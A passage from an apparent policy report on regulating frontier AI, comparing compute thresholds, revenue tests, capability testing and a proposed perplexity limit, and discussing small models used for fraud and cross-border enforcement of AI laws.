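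| Test capabilities | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities the testers fail to bring out, and models nobody submits | The most, and the most skilled | Every new model passes, or users find abilities the tests missed |

Lawmakers who raise the threshold on a schedule have to predict spending. Suppose that during the boom they had scheduled a 10^26 FLOP threshold to rise fivefold every year. If a plateau began when the leader's largest run was 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would exceed the leader's runs in less than two years and the law would cover nobody. Multiplying the threshold by 1.49 each year would be safer. Under a plateau, this schedule would match the frontier-relative threshold, and nobody would have to find out who trained the largest model.

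A revenue test protects small companies from legal costs, which is reasonable, but revenue doesn't measure access to chips. DeepSeek's revenue, for example, is close to the threshold, but the company was raising many times that amount from investors. New York once had a test based on a developer's compute, which was a better measure of resources, but an amendment replaced it with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

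Capability tests are the only option in the table that targets the danger directly, but they go out of date as models learn to answer every question. Testers also can't examine every model, so they need a way to choose which ones to test.

The most promising arrangement for a plateau therefore combines a compute threshold with capability testing. Regulators would keep the threshold low and fixed, and require only something cheap of developers who cross it, such as registering the run and submitting the results of a standard test. Models that did well on dangerous tasks would get the expensive review, whoever made them. Kumar and Manning similarly suggest lightening the burden on less risky models while building up capacity for the rest. California already has two tiers, but it sorts developers by revenue rather than models by risk.

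Lawmakers may not act quickly enough. In its 2025 study of model counts, Epoch AI warned that regulators would have to raise their thresholds or cope with many models. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of its threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, though experts and EU governments had urged one. The Act's text of 27 July still contained the original threshold.

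### Models too small for any threshold

Some harmful uses of AI need so little compute that no workable threshold could catch them. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined test results for over 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to score 35% on a set of six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year.

Puri then estimated the computing power needed to run disinformation campaigns, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfake schemes, basing the scale of each on a real case. Ten Nvidia V100s, chips released in 2017, would be enough for even the highest estimate, and a buyer could get them second-hand for thousands of dollars. Puri assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these jobs. He admits nobody has fully shown this, but cites suggestive evidence, including an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion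 parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

Lowering the limits wouldn't solve this, because limits low enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also stop ordinary work. Puri made the same measurements for protein research, call-centre transcription and training a recommendation system, among other jobs, and each needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns.

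This is a good objection to relying on compute thresholds alone, but a weaker one to having them at all. Most of Puri's examples are fraud and manipulation, while the American laws are meant to prevent events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Banks, phone companies and the police can do more about voice-cloning scams than an AI regulator. The objection would become much stronger if small models could help with biological weapons, and judging by the $80,000 calculation, five years of better methods and chips could bring that closer.

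### Perplexity as a yardstick

A measure of the model itself would avoid some of these problems. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported. Their colleague Jakub Pachocki suggested measuring this by perplexity, which, like loss, falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

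For a regulator worried about followers, one clear advantage of a perplexity threshold over a FLOP threshold is that it wouldn't need to be revised every year as training methods improve. If better methods let a developer reach the same perplexity with a hundredth of the compute, the new model would fall below the FLOP threshold but still meet the perplexity threshold.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The evidence supports the first point, since much of the recent progress in reasoning models hasn't shown up in loss. The third point follows from the first, because a developer close to the limit could stop improving its pretrained model and put the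 rest of its compute into reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't measure.

The regulator would also have to measure perplexity very precisely. Under the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues use, reducing the loss by 0.01 at around 10^26 FLOP takes twice the compute, so a measurement error of that size could affect the result as much as doubling a training run. The regulator would also need a text sample that no developer had trained on and access to the pretrained model as well as the finished product, neither of which is needed to register runs by FLOP.

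Perplexity could still work as a second check on pretrained models that are unusually good for their compute. If it were the only trigger, it would miss too much, and followers that specialise in reinforcement learning would benefit most.

### Developers in many countries

A compute threshold in one country's law doesn't apply to every developer that crosses it. Kumar and Manning note that neither the EU nor the United States would apply its rules to models that developers train and release only elsewhere, such as in China. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. But its duties fall on whoever trained the model, so an American company that merely hosts a Chinese open-weight model has none. The state's attorney general could sue the Chinese developer, but would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

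The EU has more leverage over companies that want to sell there. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. Blocking market access is a serious threat to a company with millions of European customers, but it would matter little to a state laboratory and can't remove weights that people have already downloaded.

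Regulators can learn about foreign runs from the cloud companies that rent out the chips. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can estimate the largest run the customer could have done on them. The American licence rule of November 2026 should give the US government some of this information about Chinese developers that rent abroad. Other governments would need similar reports from their own data centres, and a common way of counting compute so that a run split between two countries doesn't fall below the threshold in both. Runs that developers do at home on their own chips would still be hard to detect.

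Testing is easier to share. The British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 together, and open weights let institutes run such tests without the developer's cooperation. A country with only a few specialists could rely on these results instead of repeating the tests, which would also help with the staff shortage in Brussels.

Formal cooperation is only beginning. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed. The EU supports it, but the United States opposes international regulation, arguing that it would slow innovation. Unless the United States joined, the body would lack authority over the country where most of the leaders are. It would also need China to join in order to cover many of the followers that a plateau would bring closer to the frontier,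 and inspecting those followers' data centres would raise the same monitoring problems as a joint pause.
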